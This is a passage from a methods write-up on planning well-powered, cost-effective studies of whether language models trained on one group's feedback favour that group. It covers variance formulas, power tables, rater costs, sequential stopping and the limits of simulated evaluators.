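Judd and colleagues found this kind of ceiling in psychological experiments where people respond to a sample of targets, such as photographs of faces. With only eight highly varied targets, power levelled off far below 100% even as the number of participants rose into the thousands. They wrote that this surprises researchers, many of whom assume that enough participants will always give enough power. In one field they cite, the average study had 80 participants and 12 targets. The imbalance has been even greater in studies that train a language model for each group.

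Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging the sample whose units vary more or, if the units vary about equally, the smaller one. Going from 10 to 20 units usually helps more than going from 300 to 310. In a study of raters, the training runs are nearly always the smaller sample.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study. Showing a published pair of models to new evaluators tests only whether the result holds for other evaluators. Researchers need new trainers and new training runs to test whether it holds more widely.

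The example depends on an assumed value for a, and I don't know of a good estimate. None of the language-model studies described so far trained several models on fresh raters from the same group. With five runs per group, the smallest detectable contrast would be 0.26 if a were 0.01, but 0.73 if a were 0.16. A pilot with three or four runs for one trainer group, judged by both evaluator groups, would give at least a rough value before the researcher commits to a full design.

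### Adding groups

With k groups, the variance of the own-group term is roughly:

(a/2R + b/2E + s/n) / (k − 1)

This formula leaves out prompts and assumes that a run's appeal to one evaluator group is independent of its appeal to another. With two groups, it gives a quarter of the contrast's variance, which is correct because the own-group term is half the contrast. Each additional group makes the estimate of the shared own-group term more precise, even if the numbers of runs and evaluators per group stay the same.

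Żatuchin calculated how much this helps in tables where AI models judge one another's writing. The calculation assumes that each model chooses its own text five percentage points more often than the main effects predict:

| Models | Judgements per cell | Judgements in total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
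| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Eight models with 12,800 judgements do as well as five models with 75,000, again because more judgements can't reduce part of the variance, in this case real variation between cells. The same is true of the data that Żatuchin re-analysed. The film table had about 500 judgements per cell, more than twice as many as the product table, but because its cells varied more, its power to detect a five-point preference was 42%, against 82% for products.

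These figures come from one-sided tests, and Żatuchin considers them accurate to about 10 percentage points. With three models, the paper's relabelling test never gives a p-value below 1/6, so three models can't be enough for that test to detect a ten-point preference, contrary to the paper's claim. The models in these tables weren't trained on different groups' feedback, so variation between cells may be quite different in a study of people.

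More groups also mean more work. Here is the earlier design with five runs per group, assuming 100 trainers for each run:

| Groups | Trainers | Training runs | Evaluators | Judgements | Answers per evaluator | Detectable own-group term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20 | 800 | 32,000 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 30 | 1,200 | 72,000 | 60 | 0.09 |
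| 8 | 4,000 | 40 | 1,600 | 128,000 | 80 | 0.08 |

The numbers of trainers, runs and evaluators grow in proportion to the number of groups, but the number of judgements grows with its square.

A researcher with only ten training runs could use them for two groups with five runs each or ten groups with one run each. The runs contribute a/10 to the variance of the own-group term in the first design and a/18 in the second. Having a single run per group is also less of a problem with ten groups, because the researcher can use the 90 off-diagonal cells to estimate how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to in-group preference. The ten-group design allows conclusions about groups of this kind on average but reveals very little about any one group, so a company that wants to know about India and Brazil still needs repeated runs for each.

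### What raters cost

Lerner and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 1,000 annotators, including the platforms' commissions. Each annotator labelled 20 pairs of comments, which works out to about $4 per person and 20 cents per pair. Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators $8 an hour. If reading and rating an answer takes a minute, the 8,000 judgements in the two-group example would take 133 hours and cost about $1,070 at that rate, excluding any platform fee. At Lerner and colleagues' $4 per person, the 400 evaluators would cost $1,600.

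The trainers cost more. If each run uses 100 people who make 20 comparisons each, a run costs $400. The whole two-group study then costs:

| Runs per group | Evaluators per group | Trainers | Evaluators' pay | Total | Detectable contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 600 | $800 | $4,800 | $5,600 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $5,600 | 0.40 |
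| 10 | 200 | $8,000 | $1,600 | $9,600 | 0.31 |

Spending an extra $3,200 lowers the smallest detectable contrast by only 0.01 if the money goes to evaluators, but halves it if the money goes to training runs. At these prices, five runs and 200 evaluators per group is close to the best way to divide $5,600.

Two thousand comparisons per run may be too few, though. The models in *PLURAL* learned from about 18,000 generated examples per country. If people supplied that many comparisons at 20 cents each, a run would cost $3,600 and ten runs $36,000, while the evaluators would still cost $1,600. Each run also has a computing cost, which Ali and colleagues kept down with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. For models of the size they trained, paying people is likely to cost more than computing.

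A larger budget also doesn't help when too few raters are available. Agarwal and colleagues trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but had no people judge them, because Prolific had too few participants in either country. Lerner and colleagues had the same problem with non-binary raters. Agarwal and colleagues' evaluator groups were small even in the countries where they could recruit. With 33 evaluators per group and the values assumed above, differences between evaluators would add 0.015 to the variance, nearly as much as the variation between runs adds in a study with five runs per group.

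### Reusing raters from existing data

Trainers' feedback can come from existing data, as long as the data include each rater's background. Ali and colleagues have published their dataset, but it is too small to split across several training runs per group.

Community Alignment, the preference data set that Agarwal and colleagues used for comparison, is more promising. If its roughly 3,500 annotators are spread evenly across the five countries, each country could fill seven panels of 100. Some of its conversations also start from the same prompts, so a researcher could keep the material similar across trainer groups.

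The survey behind *PLURAL* is another possible source of trainers. *PLURAL* uses 100 respondents per country, but the survey covers 92 countries and typically has at least 1,200 respondents in each. Agarwal and colleagues say their method works for the full survey, so a researcher could draw up to a dozen separate panels of 100 per country. But the trainers would still be survey respondents whose answers an AI model has turned into preferences.

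Researchers can't draw the evaluators from existing data, because nobody in those datasets has seen the new models' answers. But a study that pays only for evaluators would cost $1,600 in the example above, regardless of the number of training runs.

### Splitting one pool into several runs

When the number of trainers is fixed, the researcher can train one model on all of them or several models on parts of the pool. The variance between runs, a, has two sources. One is chance in the training process, such as the order in which the model sees the data. The other is the choice of raters, and it shrinks as the panel for each run gets larger. If u is the variance due to training and w/m is the variance due to a panel of m raters, then a pool of M trainers per group divided into R runs gives:

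2a/R = 2u/R + 2w/M

The raters' part, 2w/M, depends only on the total number of trainers. Splitting the trainers across several runs leaves it unchanged but reduces the part due to training. Suppose half the assumed variance of 0.04 comes from training and half from a panel of 100 raters. With 500 trainers per group, a single run contributes 0.048 to the variance of the contrast, while five runs of 100 trainers each contribute 0.016 in total. The detectable contrast falls from 0.64 to 0.40, and the analyst can estimate how much runs vary.

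Each small run uses less feedback, so it may show a smaller contrast. In this example, splitting the pool helps only if the small runs show at least 63% of the contrast that the large run would. The researcher can check this in advance by training models on 100, 250 and 500 people's feedback and comparing how well each predicts the choices of other members of the group.

Training again on the same raters' data with a different random seed costs even less because it requires no new raters. Averaging over seeds reduces random variation from training but not variation from the choice of raters, so the analysis doesn't count the extra models as separate training runs.

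### Giving evaluators less to read

Each evaluator can read only some of the answers, so a study can add training runs without collecting more judgements. The ten answers that an evaluator reads from each trainer group can come from ten different runs.

The same applies to prompts. Judd and colleagues compare ways of using 30 participants who give 15 responses each. The study has 15 targets if everyone responds to the same ones, 45 if the researcher divides the participants into three sets of ten and gives each set its own targets, and 450 if every participant gets different targets. Each participant still gives 15 responses, but power can rise a lot because the peculiarities of individual targets average out. Judd and colleagues warn that finding 450 targets may be impossible. That is a serious obstacle with photographs of faces, but a language model can easily answer 450 prompts, so the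 researcher only has to find the prompts.

This determines whether c/P can be ignored, as it was in the worked example. If c is 0.2, ten prompts add 0.02 to the variance, which is more than the runs add in a study with five runs per group, while two hundred prompts add 0.001.

With many groups, an evaluator can also skip some of the models. In a study of eight groups, each person might read answers from their own group's models and from those of two other groups, which the researcher varies from person to person. Each person then reads 30 answers instead of the 80 in the full design. Because everyone judges their own group's models and some others, a regression can still separate leniency from in-group preference.

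Spreading 36 cells over twelve groups instead of six, as the biologists advise, lowers the variance of the own-group term by about 38% if every cell is equally noisy. But it also doubles the number of trainer groups, and their feedback is the expensive part of the study.

If ratings have normally distributed errors and the models are close in quality, one head-to-head choice between two answers carries about 64% as much information as separate ratings of both. Choices are therefore more efficient only if they take less than 64% as long as the separate ratings. Any time saved mainly helps reduce the last term of the formula, 4s/n, which was the smallest in the worked example. Choices are more useful for avoiding differences in how groups use a rating scale.

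### Stopping early

A researcher can collect data in batches and stop once the answer is clear, but using an ordinary significance test after each batch produces too many false positives. If no preference exists, a researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each test brings the rate back to 5%.

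In a crossed study, each batch should include new evaluators and at least one new training run per trainer group, with new trainers. If each batch adds evaluators but the models stay the same, the estimate converges on the preference for those particular models, and the researcher may stop early, very confident in a result that reflects a quirk of one training run.

A safer way to save resources is to estimate the variances a and b from a first batch, use the formula to choose the final number of runs and evaluators, and calculate the preference contrast only at the end. Because the choice doesn't depend on whether the preference looks significant, it has little effect on the rate of false positives.

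### Simulated evaluators

Simulated evaluators would be the cheapest option, but language models imitate the ratings of particular groups poorly, as the opening section described. A newer result suggests that a model may also react to different groups in almost the same way.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice and included a cue to whether the user was Black or White: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit description. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue.

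The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the shifts from two different types of cue for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. The way the prompt conveyed a person's race therefore mattered more than which race it was. The choice of cue sometimes reversed the result, as in legal advice from GPT-5.2, where some cues made favourable answers more common for Black users and others made them less common.

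If simulated evaluators behave like this, the columns of the table will be nearly identical and the own-group term will be close to zero, regardless of what real people think. Replacing names with explicit descriptions could also change the result.

The evidence is indirect, because the models were giving advice to users and weren't judging answers on a group's behalf. A correlation of 0.98 could also occur with a constant difference between the groups. Some of the similarity may come from the presence of added text, since a line about the user can change an answer regardless of what the line says. The correlation was lower, about 0.89, with explicit descriptions, which are closest to how researchers set up simulated judges.

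Simulated people may also vary too little. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün simulated 5,000 Americans with different ages, incomes, educations and personalities. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B model on 50,000 simulated preferences and used a compressed copy of the original model to score how well the trained model suited each person. When they tried to include random intercepts, the estimated variances of those intercepts were close to zero, so they used ordinary regression with a correction for repeated answers. They reported that more educated simulated people benefited more from the training, with p < 0.001, but the coefficient was 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

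A researcher using simulated people can make almost any difference statistically significant by generating more of them. Simulated people are also a poor guide for planning a study of real people. If a pilot with simulated evaluators puts b near zero, the formula will give a sample size of only a few evaluators per group.
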